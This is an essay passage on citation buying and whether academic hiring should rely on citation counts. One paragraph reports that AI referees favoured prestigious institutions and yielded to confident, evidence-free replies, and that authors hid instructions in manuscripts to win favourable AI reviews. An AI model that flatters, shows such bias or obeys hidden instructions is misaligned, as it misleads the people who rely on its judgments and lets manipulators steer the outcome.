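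If evaluators gave up only journal metrics, much of the citation trade would continue, because clients buy citations to raise their personal counts, and a committee that ignores impact factors may still look at the h-index. After investigating the fake preprints, Baltes concluded that citation counting was "almost meaningless" and that academia needed to move away from it. Even without manipulation, a citation count does not show whether the citing authors relied on a paper, criticised it or mentioned it in passing.

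The main argument for keeping metrics is that evaluators cannot read everything. Researchers publish more than three million articles a year, and a committee with 200 applicants will not read all of their papers closely. Citation counts are easy to obtain, reflect the choices of many readers, and can draw attention to good work by someone without a famous employer or influential friends. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) makes a similar case for journal metrics, which allow comparisons between publishers and over time. Clarivate sells these metrics and so benefits from their continued use, but evaluators do need some common measure.

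Alternatives to citation counts have weaknesses too. Committees that stop using counts may rely more on reputation. Language models could read more papers than people can, but *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI referees favoured prestigious institutions and gave in to confident replies that offered no evidence. Authors have also hidden instructions in manuscripts to obtain favourable AI reviews. Replacing citation counts with AI reviews would therefore give manipulators a different target.

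Fifty bought citations add 50% to the total of a researcher with 100 citations, but only 0.5% to that of a department with 10,000. A citation rule like Prince Sultan University's can still inflate the count of a whole institution. Relying on counts is hardest to defend when evaluating early-career researchers, because a small purchase changes their totals the most and a single appointment matters most to them.

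A committee can limit the damage by using citation counts only to decide what to examine, then reading a few of each finalist's papers. It can also check where the citations come from. If ten obscure preprints supply a third of them, the committee should leave those citations out and ask the candidate about them. It should not reject the candidate on that evidence alone, because anyone with $300 could then eliminate a rival by buying citations to the rival's papers.
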